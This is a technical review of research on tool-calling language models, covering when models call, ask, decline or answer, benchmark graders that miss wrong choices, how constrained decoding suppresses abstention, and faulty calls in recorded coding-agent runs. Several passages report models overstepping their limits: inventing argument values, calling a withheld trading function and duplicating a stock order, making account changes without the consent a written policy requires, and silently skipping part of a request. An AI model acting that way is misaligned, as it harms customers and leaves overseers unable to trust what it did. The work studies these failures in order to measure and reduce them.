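More training data didn't help. After training on 6,000 examples, Qwen3 4B made 1.00 calls per task, up from 0.94. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the number stayed at 0.94. This kind of training teaches the model to imitate good examples, but the objective doesn't penalize extra calls. The researchers note that a stronger training objective might work.

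## Whether models ask or decline when a tool or argument is missing

A model may be able to answer a question without a tool, but it needs a function to carry out an action such as sending a refund. If a required argument is missing, as when a customer wants a refund but gives no order number, the model should ask for it. If no suitable function exists, as when she wants the name on her warranty changed and none of the shop's four functions can do that, the model should decline, because more details from her wouldn't make the change possible.

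A confidence threshold can block a bad call whether a tool or an argument is missing, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should write instead. Many models choose the wrong response, and a widely used grader marks many of these mistakes as correct.

### Call, ask, decline or answer

BFCL's single-turn Irrelevance category checks only that a model makes no call. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests what the model does instead. Each request has four possible responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement that the model can't help, and a direct answer. Every request requires live information, a database or some other tool, so the direct answer is always made up.

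The researchers started from BFCL's user-contributed requests and had Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, produce up to three questions from each:

- The original request, for which a call is correct.
- The same request without one required argument, for which a follow-up question is correct. They used only functions with at least two required arguments, so that the request still had some content.
- A related request that the function can't serve, for which declining is correct. For example, a user asks for a student's grades when the only function looks up student records. BFCL's mismatches are often much more obvious.

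The test has 3,652 questions. Ross and colleagues grade open models by comparing the length-adjusted probabilities that a model assigns to four prewritten responses.

Eight open models scored between 42.7% and 50.9% on When2Call, where a model that always called a tool would score 35.5%. Size made little difference, since Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.5% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 46.1%. Good results on BFCL's Irrelevance category didn't carry over to When2Call. xLAM 7B, a model specialized for tool calling, had the highest Irrelevance score of the eight (79.8%) but the lowest When2Call score.

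The Llama models called tools too readily, and Llama 3.1 8B chose a call on 67% of the questions that came with no functions. The Qwen and xLAM models asked for a missing argument more than half the time, but they rarely declined when no function fitted and tended to invent an answer or ask for more information instead.

The researchers had three closed GPT-4 models answer 300 of the questions in free form, then used GPT-4-Turbo to sort the responses into the four classes. The models' accuracy ranged from 54% to 64%, and GPT-4-Turbo itself scored highest.

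### Training a model to hold back

Ross and colleagues also trained two small Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models in three ways. They trained the baseline on public examples of tool calls. For a second version, they added When2Call's training examples, which include asking and declining. For a third, they applied preference optimization to the baseline. This method uses pairs of right and wrong responses to the same request to make the right one relatively more likely. Half of the pairs contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, to keep the model from simply learning to avoid calls.

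| Model and training | When2Call accuracy | Calls when no function is listed | Correct calls on BFCL | Correct restraint on BFCL Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 47.8% | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, added examples | 67.8% | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference pairs | 69.1% | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, baseline | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, added examples | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
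| 8B, preference pairs | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding examples made both models better at withholding calls but worse at making correct ones. Preference pairs avoided that loss on the 8B model and reduced it on the 4B model.

The 8B model trained on preference pairs did better on the free-form test, where it wrote its own responses, than when it chose among prewritten ones. This suggests that the models didn't just learn the pipeline's phrasing, although the same kind of pipeline produced the training and test questions. Real customers' requests may still be harder than these synthetic ones. The researchers manually estimated that 8% of the questions and 6% of the answers have quality problems.

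### A wrong choice that the final state hides

When2Call grades a single response. In BFCL's multi-turn conversations, the model can recover from a bad choice, and the grader checks the state of the simulated system. Zhao and colleagues examined whether this grader catches wrong choices in the missing-parameter and missing-function categories. (Their "calibration" is action-class choice, not the calibration of probabilities.)

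A classifier sorts responses into tool calls, questions, refusals and confirmations, identifying calls by syntax and the other three by key phrases. Gold Action Recall (GAR) is the share of conversations in which the model takes the right class of action on at least one turn.

One of their cases shows how a wrong choice can pass:

1. The user requests something that requires an access token but doesn't provide one. The model should ask for it.
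2. The model calls the function with `my_token`, a value it made up.
3. The grader skips this turn, because the reference solution has no call here to compare.
4. On the next turn, the user supplies the real token, as the benchmark's script always has him do.
5. The model finishes the task with the real token. The final state matches the reference, and the conversation passes.

GAR counts this conversation as a miss because the model never asked. In a real shop, the fourth step might never happen, since a customer has no reason to give a number nobody asked for. An invented value can also do damage before anyone corrects it, because `order_id="12345"` might be another customer's order.

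Accuracy can exceed GAR only if some conversations pass without the model taking the right action. If 75 of 100 conversations pass but the model asks the necessary question in only 10, at least 65 passed without it. When accuracy is higher than GAR, the gap is therefore a lower bound on the number of wrong choices the grader missed. The grader can also miss wrong choices when accuracy is below GAR. If a model asks in 80 of 100 conversations and 40 pass, those 40 could include all 20 in which it never asked.

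### Which models ask and which decline

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models on 200 conversations in each of four categories. The table gives six of them:

| Model | Accuracy, all categories | Asks when an argument is missing | Accuracy on those conversations | Declines when a function is missing | Accuracy on those conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 24.0% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
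| xLAM-2-70b | 77.5% | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4% | 84.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |

Hammer-2.1-7B, another model specialized for tool calling, asked a question in one of the 200 missing-argument conversations, while the similarly sized Qwen3-8B asked in 168. xLAM-2-70b had the highest accuracy of all 26 models but rarely asked or declined. It passed 74.5% of the missing-argument conversations, and at least 89% of those it passed contained no question (66.0 of the 74.5 percentage points). Gemini 3 Pro ranks far below it on accuracy but chose the right kind of action much more often.

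Most general-purpose models asked for missing arguments more readily than they declined when a tool was missing. For example, when a user told Qwen3-8B to fill up the car without giving an amount, it asked how many liters. When the refuelling function was missing, it skipped that part of the request without comment and started the engine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking resembles ordinary conversation, while declining goes against training that rewards calls. This is plausible, but they ran no training experiments to test it. Size again seems to matter less than training. Across Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the rate of asking stayed between 78.5% and 84.0%, while accuracy on the same conversations rose from 26.5% to 41.0%.

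GAR has a weakness of its own, because a model that asks questions all the time would score 100% on missing arguments. For four models, the published totals make it possible to work out how often each one asked or declined in the 600 conversations where that was not the target action:

| Model | Asks, argument missing | Asks, other conversations | Declines, function missing | Declines, other conversations |
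|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 61% | 40% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 31% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 38% | 41% | 33% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 20% | 6% | 10% | 7% |

Much of Qwen3-8B's high score therefore reflects a general tendency to ask, and Llama 3.1 8B declined nearly as often when it had the function as when it didn't. The classifier relies on key phrases, so it may have counted some polite offers of further help as questions. Counting only the turn on which the argument was missing lowers Qwen3-8B's rate from 84% to 66% and xLAM-2-8b's from 19.5% to 15.5%, which still leaves a large gap between them.

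### What an audit and a second benchmark add

Zhao and colleagues had two instances of Claude Opus 4.7 label 200 recorded cases to check what happened in individual conversations. The two agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on five main labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because two instances of the same model could easily make the same mistakes.

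In 72 of 78 missing-function cases, the model called the function that the benchmark had withheld. (The paper attributes all 78 to xLAM-2-8b, but its appendix lists only 48 such cases for that model, so some probably came from other models.) In one case, a user wanted to buy Tesla shares, and xLAM-2-8b placed an order for 150 even though the order function was unavailable. When the function became available on the next turn, the model ordered them again, and the duplicate corrupted the account. Checking each call against the current list of functions would block such calls.

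Results on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, suggest that a model's tendency to ask can vary between benchmarks. In 36 tasks, the simulated customer holds back information until asked. xLAM-2-8b seldom asked on BFCL but asked in all 36 of these tasks, though it passed only two of the eight airline tasks and one of the 28 retail tasks. Hammer-2.1-7B asked in one airline task and five retail tasks.

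τ²-bench also provides data on confirmation, the remaining action class. Its written policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to the database, such as a refund, but its grader never checks for consent. Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 29% of its changes in the airline tasks and 34% in retail. GPT-5.4 obtained it every time, though GPT-5.4 was also the judge.

### Changing the context has mixed effects

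Zhao and colleagues then tried to change six models' choices during a conversation by editing the text they read. In one test, whenever a model ended its turn without a call, software deleted the model's last message, listed the results of earlier calls, and told the model to make another call if any part of the request was unfinished. On ordinary conversations, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, lowered ToolACE-2-8B's by 21.0, and hardly changed GPT-5.4's. ToolACE-2-8B had made calls in every conversation even without the added prompt, and the prompt led it to make further calls that damaged a correct state.

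In another test, software withdrew any call that named an unlisted function or used a value the model hadn't been given, then told the model not to use a tool on that turn. Models then declined more often when a function was missing. ToolACE-2-8B's rate rose from 12.5% to 48.5%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 65.5% to 89.0%. But accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on missing arguments dropped by 30 points.

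The software stepped in at the first suspicious call, which was often the wrong time. For the five open models, only 11% to 49% of these interventions came on the turn where the model should have asked or declined. When the researchers replaced the suspicious call with a fixed refusal, but only on the correct turn, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 points. The software identified the correct turn from the benchmark's own markers, which a real shop would not have.

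### Replacing doubtful calls with "I don't know"

A shop has to identify doubtful calls from the request and the model's output. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, train a classifier to do this from repeated answers. They evaluate it with the IDK Score:

IDK Score = (C − I) / N

The score is (C − I)/N, where C is the number of correct calls, I is the number of incorrect calls, and N is the total. Answering "I don't know" instead of making a call scores zero. A wrong call subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so the score suits mistakes much less serious than a wrong refund.

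The filter works in four steps:

1. The model answers the same request between two and five times.
2. The software measures how much the answers differ. It can use the text alone, add token probabilities, or also add the model's final hidden states.
3. A random forest estimates whether the group of answers is reliable. In training, a group counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct.
4. If the estimated uncertainty is above a threshold, the software replaces the call with "I don't know". The researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest IDK Score on the training data.

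For training data, they had GPT-4.1-mini write five new versions of each request in four BFCL categories, with the same functions and reference answers. They then tested the filter on the original requests from those categories, so the functions and answers were not new to it. Four other test sets give a fairer picture. The table shows Llama 3.2 3B's IDK Score without the filter, and how much each version of the filter changed it:

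| Requests | Score without filter | Change, text only | Change, with token probabilities | Change, with hidden states too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Categories used for training* | | | | |
| Simple, Python | 0.710 | −0.025 | +0.028 | +0.033 |
| Multiple | 0.700 | +0.025 | +0.050 | +0.060 |
| Parallel | 0.570 | +0.055 | +0.110 | +0.100 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.320 | +0.145 | +0.185 | +0.170 |
| *Other requests* | | | | |
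| Irrelevance | 0.025 | +0.017 | +0.192 | +0.204 |
| Simple, Java | −0.100 | +0.150 | +0.100 | +0.090 |
| Simple, JavaScript | 0.280 | +0.080 | +0.120 | +0.100 |
| APIGen | 0.342 | +0.111 | +0.190 | +0.199 |

The filter helped on nearly every set, including those outside its training categories. On the Irrelevance set, most of the improvement came from token probabilities, and differences in the text helped almost not at all. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that token probabilities detect calls to unsuitable functions better than repeated samples do.

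The filter also blocks correct calls. Blocking a wrong call adds 1 to the total used to compute the IDK Score, and blocking a correct one subtracts 1. On the 400 simple Python requests, the text-only filter lowered the score by 0.025, so it must have blocked ten more correct calls than wrong ones. The version using all the features blocked 13 more wrong calls than correct ones, which could mean 13 wrong and none correct, or 50 wrong and 37 correct. Broecker and colleagues don't report the separate counts, which a team would need to score the filter with its own weights for each kind of error.

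They attribute some of the lost calls to harmless differences in formatting, such as `3x^2` versus `3*x^2`. Like other scores based on agreement, the filter also misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. In one example, all five calls passed a list of integers when the user wanted the average of decimal numbers.

"I don't know" also fits both a missing argument and a missing tool, so a customer who receives this reply can't tell whether to supply an order number or contact someone else.

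### Choosing which question to ask

To ask a useful question, a system has to work out which argument is missing and how much the answer would help. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, do this with the function's schema. The language model proposes calls and leaves unknown arguments blank. Their system, SAGE-Agent, then gives each argument a certainty:

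- 1 if the model has filled it in
- 1/n if it is blank and has n possible values
- 0.0001 if it is blank and the possible values are unlimited

The certainty of a call is the product over its arguments. To compare questions, the system uses the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the average amount by which an answer would raise the probability of the most likely call. It subtracts a penalty for repetition:

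score = EVPI − λ × (times the system has already asked about these arguments)

Suppose the shop adds `book_pickup(order_id, day)`, and a customer writes, "Please collect my return." She has four recent orders, and the courier comes on Tuesdays and Fridays, so eight calls are possible, each with probability 1/8.

| Question | Best probability now | Average best probability after the answer | EVPI |
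|---|---|---|---|
| Which order? | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Which day? | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Which order, and which day? | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 |

The system asks the combined question if the language model proposes it, because the penalty applies only to repeated questions. If the model proposes only the two single questions, the system asks about the order first. Once the customer answers "4417", two calls remain at 0.5 each, and asking about the day is worth 0.5. She says Friday, and the system books the pickup.

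If she replies that she'll have to check, the system stops asking and executes one of the two calls, with a 50% chance of booking the wrong day. Asking again would still be worth 0.5, but the repetition penalty, with λ = 0.5 as in the experiments, reduces the score to 0. This is below the stopping threshold of 0.05, which is a tenth of the best call's probability.

For a pickup, this is a nuisance. If a wrong refund loses 9 points and a correct one earns 1, running a refund call with a 50% chance of being right loses 4 points on average. The rule ignores how serious an error is, and once it stops asking, it always executes a call. *Value of Information* (2026) instead measures the gain from a question in terms of the task's stakes and subtracts a fixed penalty per question. A system using this method can ask about a refund but not about an equally uncertain detail of a help-page search.

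The certainties in SAGE-Agent are also assumed rather than measured. Each order gets 1/4, even though the customer may be far more likely to mean her latest order than one from last month. A more serious problem is that any value the model fills in counts as certain. If the model writes `my_token`, the argument gets a 1 and the system doesn't ask about it. The method therefore works only with a model that leaves unknown arguments blank, which Hammer and xLAM often failed to do on BFCL. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model report its confidence in the action separately from its uncertainty about the request, but this also depends on the model recognizing that information is missing.

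### Fewer questions, slightly better calls

Suri and colleagues tested the system on ClarifyBench, a benchmark they built that covers document editing, vehicle control, share trading, travel and file management. Some requests are complete, some lack up to three arguments, and some would cause an error if the agent followed them literally. A language model simulates the user and answers only the question it is asked.

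They compared SAGE-Agent with several alternatives, including a basic agent that can ask questions and a version of it with details of the schema in its prompt. The table gives the share of required calls made with correct arguments, followed by the average number of questions per task, all with GPT-4o:

| Requests | Basic agent | Agent with schema details | SAGE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments missing | 42.9%, 2.68 | 55.7%, 2.56 | 59.7%, 1.39 |
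| Complete | 61.2%, 2.15 | 68.1%, 2.10 | 71.7%, 1.08 |
| Would cause an error | 58.9%, 2.21 | 61.5%, 2.03 | 67.3%, 1.26 |

The paper reports a relative gain of up to 39% over the basic agent, but most of that gain comes from putting the schema details in the prompt. On requests with missing arguments, SAGE-Agent's remaining advantage is 4.0 percentage points, which is less than two standard errors if the published spreads are standard deviations across tasks. With Qwen2.5-14B, its advantage over the best alternative is 2.1 points.

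The reduction in questions is much clearer, at nearly half. This may overstate the benefit to users, though, because one question can ask for several things. Like Qwen3-8B, SAGE-Agent also asks too often when it already has the information it needs. It averaged 1.08 questions on complete requests, compared with 1.39 when arguments were missing.

Suri and colleagues also used the certainties to train two Qwen2.5 models on When2Call's training data. They gave a larger reward for correctly calling when the call's certainty was high and for correctly asking when it was low. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal, and *CLEAT* (2026) learns the value of a question from paired task outcomes.

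When2Call's accuracy figures after training depend heavily on how one measures them:

| Model and training | Model writes its own response | Multiple choice | Comparison of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 36.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| 3B, ordinary reward | 55.0% | 40.0% | 38.4% |
| 3B, certainty-weighted reward | 65.2% | 44.7% | 35.9% |
| 7B, untrained | 36.7% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| 7B, ordinary reward | 45.1% | 44.9% | 38.2% |
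| 7B, certainty-weighted reward | 62.9% | 46.2% | 36.2% |

When the models wrote their own responses, the weighted reward beat the ordinary one by 10 points on the 3B model and 18 on the 7B model. These results matter most for an assistant, which has to write its own responses. But the gain was much smaller on multiple choice, and the weighted reward did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made responses. The training may therefore have taught the models to produce the right kind of response in a familiar format more than it improved their judgment of when to ask. The researchers also report only the best of three training runs for each setting.

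## How restricting the output format changes abstention

A model can decline to call a tool only if the output format allows it. Developers often restrict a model's output to a fixed list or format so that their program can always parse it. In tests on small models, this restriction helped the models pick the right tool when there was one, but often made them call a tool when none was suitable.

### Removing tokens and rescaling the rest

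Constrained decoding restricts a model's output to an allowed format. Before the model writes each token, software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to an allowed output to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call that sum the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*.

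Suppose a user asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and the only tool is a weather lookup. The model may output only the tool's name or "None".

| First token | Before restriction | After restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an explanation | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weather tool | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| "None" | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

The weather tool's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.625 without any new evidence that it suits the request. Without the restriction, the model might have explained that no tool covers tenancy law. If five in six of its explanations reached that conclusion, it would decline 65% of the time (0.15 + 0.50). With the restriction, it declines 37.5% of the time, or never if it uses greedy decoding.

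Names that take several tokens cause a further distortion. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that masking one token at a time does not give the model's true probabilities for valid outputs. Suppose a customer wants a replacement kettle, which none of the shop's functions can arrange. The model gives 0.5 to "None" and 0.5 to "issue". After "issue", it gives 0.9 to "_replacement", although no `issue_replacement` function exists, and 0.1 to "_refund". Without restriction, it would write "None" 50% of the time and `issue_refund` 5% of the time. Discarding the invalid outputs and rescaling would give "None" 91%. Token-by-token masking blocks "_replacement" only after the model has written "issue", so the customer gets an unwanted refund half the time. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that small models do invent plausible tool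 names.

### Separating the restriction from the early stop

A restricted model also stops as soon as it completes an allowed answer, and stopping early can itself reduce accuracy. In an extreme case, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cut the limit on Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems from 1,024 tokens to eight, and accuracy fell from 93.2% to 0.1%. A comparison of free and restricted output therefore combines the effect of restricting the format with the effect of stopping early.

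Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, separates them using MetaTool, a benchmark of tool selection. Two of its files contain the same 995 requests, each with ten candidate tools. In one file the right tool is among the ten, and in the other no candidate is suitable, so the correct answer is "None". Lee drew 200 of these pairs and ran three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Only the user's request was in Korean. The prompt was identical in three conditions:

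- Free: the model writes up to 256 tokens.
- Stopped: the answer ends at the first line break.
- Restricted: the answer also ends after one line, and it has to be one of the ten tool names or "None".

"None" was always on the allowed list, so the models could still abstain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and language | "None" correct: free | Stopped | Restricted | Tool correct: free | Stopped | Restricted |
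|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Compared with free generation, restricting the output format lowered abstention accuracy in four of the six cases, by 8.8 to 29.5 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the other two. Tool selection improved in all six. Most of the 4B model's large gain in tool selection came from stopping after one tool, because its free answers often named several, which Lee counts as wrong.

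Accuracy averaged over both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, but that average is calculated as if half of all requests had no suitable tool. If every error counts equally, restriction improves the 1.7B model's overall accuracy in English only when fewer than about 30% of requests lack a suitable tool. For the 4B model, the limit is about 87%. The limits are lower if a wrong call does more harm than a missed one. Under restriction, every answer except "None" is a call, so the 0.6B model called an unsuitable tool on 64.5% of the English requests that had no suitable one.

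Restriction does not always reduce abstention. Lee, Song and colleagues also used MetaTool's English requests that have no suitable tool, and kept "None" among the allowed outputs. Under restriction, abstention accuracy fell from 83.6% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B. It rose from 43.6% to 72.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 53.5% to 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of restriction from that of stopping. Renaming the tools to match names the model tends to produce raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy under restriction to 74.5%, which suggests that unfamiliar names caused part of its loss.

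### Repaired answers are mostly unreadable ones

For the 0.6B model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points, and restricting the output format then raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free and restricted output would show a change of −0.5 points and suggest that the format hardly mattered. The 19.5-point gain is also a net figure. According to the published counts, restriction changed 330 of the 1,000 responses from wrong to right and 135 from right to wrong. Of those 330, 325 had contained no readable answer before.

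Across all six cases, restricting the output format corrected 698 abstentions that were wrong in the stopped condition, 545 of which had contained no readable answer. None was a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected for its wording. Lee concludes that restriction makes output readable without improving the model's judgment.

The 545 repairs would have prevented no wrong calls, because software makes no call whether it receives an unreadable answer or "None". A clear "None" does let the assistant tell the customer that it can't help. The published totals also imply that restricting the format turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into calls to unsuitable tools.

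Another possible explanation, besides Lee's, is that the benefit of restriction depends only on how much room there was to improve. In a wider exploratory analysis of 16 models, restriction helped more when the stopped model had made more mistakes, and there was no detectable difference between unreadable mistakes and those that were readable but wrong.

The number of repairs also depends on the prompt format. Lee had the models continue plain text, while deployed assistants normally use a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Without restriction, 9% to 65% of answers were unreadable with plain text, compared with at most 1.8% with a chat template. With a chat template, restriction would therefore have had far fewer answers to repair.

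### How much probability the restriction removes

If restriction distorts a model's choice by removing probability, it should do more damage when it removes more. In the landlord example, it removes 0.60. Lee measured the removed probability for each request from the first token of the stopped answer. Below about 0.48, the amount removed did not predict how restriction changed abstention accuracy, but above that point it predicted the change strongly. This breakpoint comes from an exploratory analysis, and its 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.52.

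Removed probability predicts harm only in some cases. Among requests where the stopped model correctly abstained in both languages, each 0.1 increase in removed probability multiplied the odds of losing the abstention by about 2.3 for the 4B model and 1.3 for the 1.7B model. The 0.6B model showed no clear relation. Repairs also became more common as removed probability rose, and this trend was clear for the 0.6B and 4B models. A high removed probability therefore suggests that restriction may change the answer, but it doesn't predict whether the new answer will be better.

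Lee had registered two predictions about language before collecting the data, and both failed. The first was that restriction would break more Korean abstentions than English ones, among requests where the stopped model had abstained correctly in both languages:

| Model | Comparisons | Broken only in Korean | Broken only in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 375 | 15 | 100 |
| 1.7B | 550 | 65 | 50 |
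| 4B | 480 | 4 | 59 |

The difference was in the opposite direction for two models and was not significant for the third. The second prediction was that removed probability would explain any difference between the languages. Restriction removed more probability in Korean on average, so Korean abstentions should have been more likely to break. But on all three models, they were less likely to break at the same level of removed probability. The cause of the language difference is unknown.

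### A schema can block tool calls altogether

Lee kept "None" on the list so that the model could always abstain. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found the opposite problem in a deployed system, where the allowed format left no way to write a tool call. The assistant had to research a company with search tools and report its findings in JSON, a structured data format. The developers turned on both the tools and a JSON schema for the report.

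Six open models, with 20 to 397 billion parameters, called tools in every run without the schema and in none with it. They could still produce the report, so the software received valid JSON and no error. One model filled the field for the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Another wrote that it needed a search but didn't make one. These are missed calls, so there is no call to score.

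The researchers traced the cause to the software that ran the Qwen models. These models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, and a JSON object can't begin with one. The software therefore masked the tag, which blocked it whatever probability the model gave it. Instructing the model to use a tool, requiring a tool call through an API setting, and fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples made no difference. Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, but the software applies the mask afterwards.

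GPT-5.4-mini called tools in every run with the same settings, so a provider can implement tools and schemas in a way that lets them work together. The comparison across models used only one request, repeated five times per condition, though more than 200 further requests to one Qwen model also produced no calls. The trace covers only Qwen's call format, so it doesn't establish the cause for the other model families.

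The remedy is to have the model call tools without a schema in a first pass, then write the report with the schema and without tools in a second. This restored tool calls in every test and kept the JSON valid, but it required an extra round of generation.

Letting the model write freely first may also reduce the distortion caused by restricting its output format. Reddy and colleagues have a model draft an answer before it writes the restricted version. This raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that restricting only the final answer, after the same reasoning, generally improves that answer by removing invalid outputs. Both results concern finding an answer, so they don't show whether a draft would also preserve a model's decision to decline.

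### Confidence scores read after restriction

Restriction never lowers the probability of an allowed output, because it divides that probability by a number that is at most 1. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, a restricted model assigned a probability of 0.46 to the wrong answer to an equation. After an unrestricted draft, it assigned a probability close to 1 to the correct answer. In the landlord example, restriction raises the weather tool's probability from 0.25 to 0.625, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. If the developer had left "None" off the list, the tool's probability would have been 1.0.

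Restriction can also change the ranking of calls. Suppose that for another request the model gives `issue_refund` 0.55 and "None" 0.45, and restriction leaves both probabilities unchanged. The refund ranks above the weather lookup before restriction (0.55 to 0.25) but below it afterwards (0.55 to 0.625). Platt scaling can't restore the original order.

A developer who uses token probabilities should therefore check whether the software reports them from before or after masking, and keep the values from before masking if possible. The developer should also set the threshold using labelled calls made under the same restriction, because the restriction changes which calls the model makes. Lee measured only accuracy, so it is still unknown how much restriction changes AUROC or calibration error in practice.

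Lee's main comparison covers three small models from one family, all run with the same software. The 4B model lost the least abstention accuracy in English, but three sizes are too few to predict what happens in much larger models. Each MetaTool request also called for at most one tool, and none required arguments, so the comparison doesn't measure how often models invent required values. For example, if a schema for `issue_refund` requires an order number, a model that has started the call can't leave the field blank or ask the customer, so it might make one up.

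## Faulty calls in recorded agent runs

Most of the tests so far grade a single decision. Recordings of agents at work also show how often faulty calls occur, whether agents repeat them, and what happens afterwards. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,398 runs in which an agent read files, edited code and ran tests to fix a software bug, and found at least one faulty call in 43.9% of them. The recordings contain no confidence scores, so this figure is not evidence of overconfidence.

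### Calls that assume something false

Every tool call depends on certain conditions. The command `python reproduce.py` requires that the file exist in the current folder and that the packages it imports be available. Shan and colleagues call a tool call hallucinated if at least one such condition is false in the workspace just before the call runs. One of their examples imports `env` from a module that only contains `Env`. Code that runs but fixes the wrong bug is not hallucinated, because all its conditions hold. By the same definition, a call to refund order 12345 is hallucinated if no such order exists, but not if the order belongs to another customer.

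The runs come from a public collection of 80,036 runs that Nebius made with a program called SWE-agent. In later rounds, according to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, the company mostly used fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one resolved run for each bug. Software picked out calls that had produced errors. Two researchers then independently compared each call with the workspace as it was when the call was made, and a third settled disagreements. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

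| | Failed runs | Resolved runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 | 4,398 |
| Runs with a hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% | 43.9% |
| Hallucinated calls per affected run | 5.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Calls of all kinds per run | 30.1 | 16.1 | 27.5 |
| Share of all calls that were hallucinated | 8.2% | 6.2% | 7.9% |

These rates understate how often the agents' calls were wrong because they leave out wrong calls that ran without an error. Of the hallucinated calls, 43% involved missing files or wrong paths, and another 42% involved missing Python modules or names.

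Malformed arguments were less common but came in bursts, with 1,220 of them in 101 runs. Such repetition can have causes other than overconfidence. In *AgentLens* (2026), 15 of 21 reviews of a Kimi K2.6 coding agent describe it retrying nearly identical malformed calls after error messages had named the missing fields. The paper traces the fault to a bug in the software that parsed the calls.

Shan and colleagues also measured how long agents took to recover from hallucinated commands with an identifiable target, such as a file or module. In 70% of cases the agent ran a corrected version, after a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30% it never did, but that isn't always a mistake, since an agent that learns a file doesn't exist may have no reason to look for it again.

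### Why failed runs contain more faulty calls

Faulty calls were more common in failed runs, but they may not have caused the failures. A hard bug can lead an agent both to guess at file names and to write a bad fix. Failed runs were also nearly twice as long, which gave the agent more chances to make a faulty call, and each faulty call can lengthen a run. The gap is smaller per call, with 8.2% of calls faulty in failed runs and 6.2% in resolved runs.

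Shan and colleagues report that the pattern also holds among bugs with both a failed and a resolved run. Bug difficulty is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but an early misunderstanding could still cause both the bad calls and the failure. The difference may also be absent in other settings. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed office tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

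Many runs succeed despite faulty calls. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed runs on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and checked whether each call could be executed. In one condition, Llama 4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan and completed 148 of 200 tasks, but 138 of those 148 runs included a call that could not be executed.

To measure the harm from a faulty call, researchers need a comparison run that has the same history up to that call but continues differently. *ToolAnchor* (2026) does this by replacing one decision in a failed run and keeping the earlier history. Shan and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own detector.

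### Checking the workspace before a call runs

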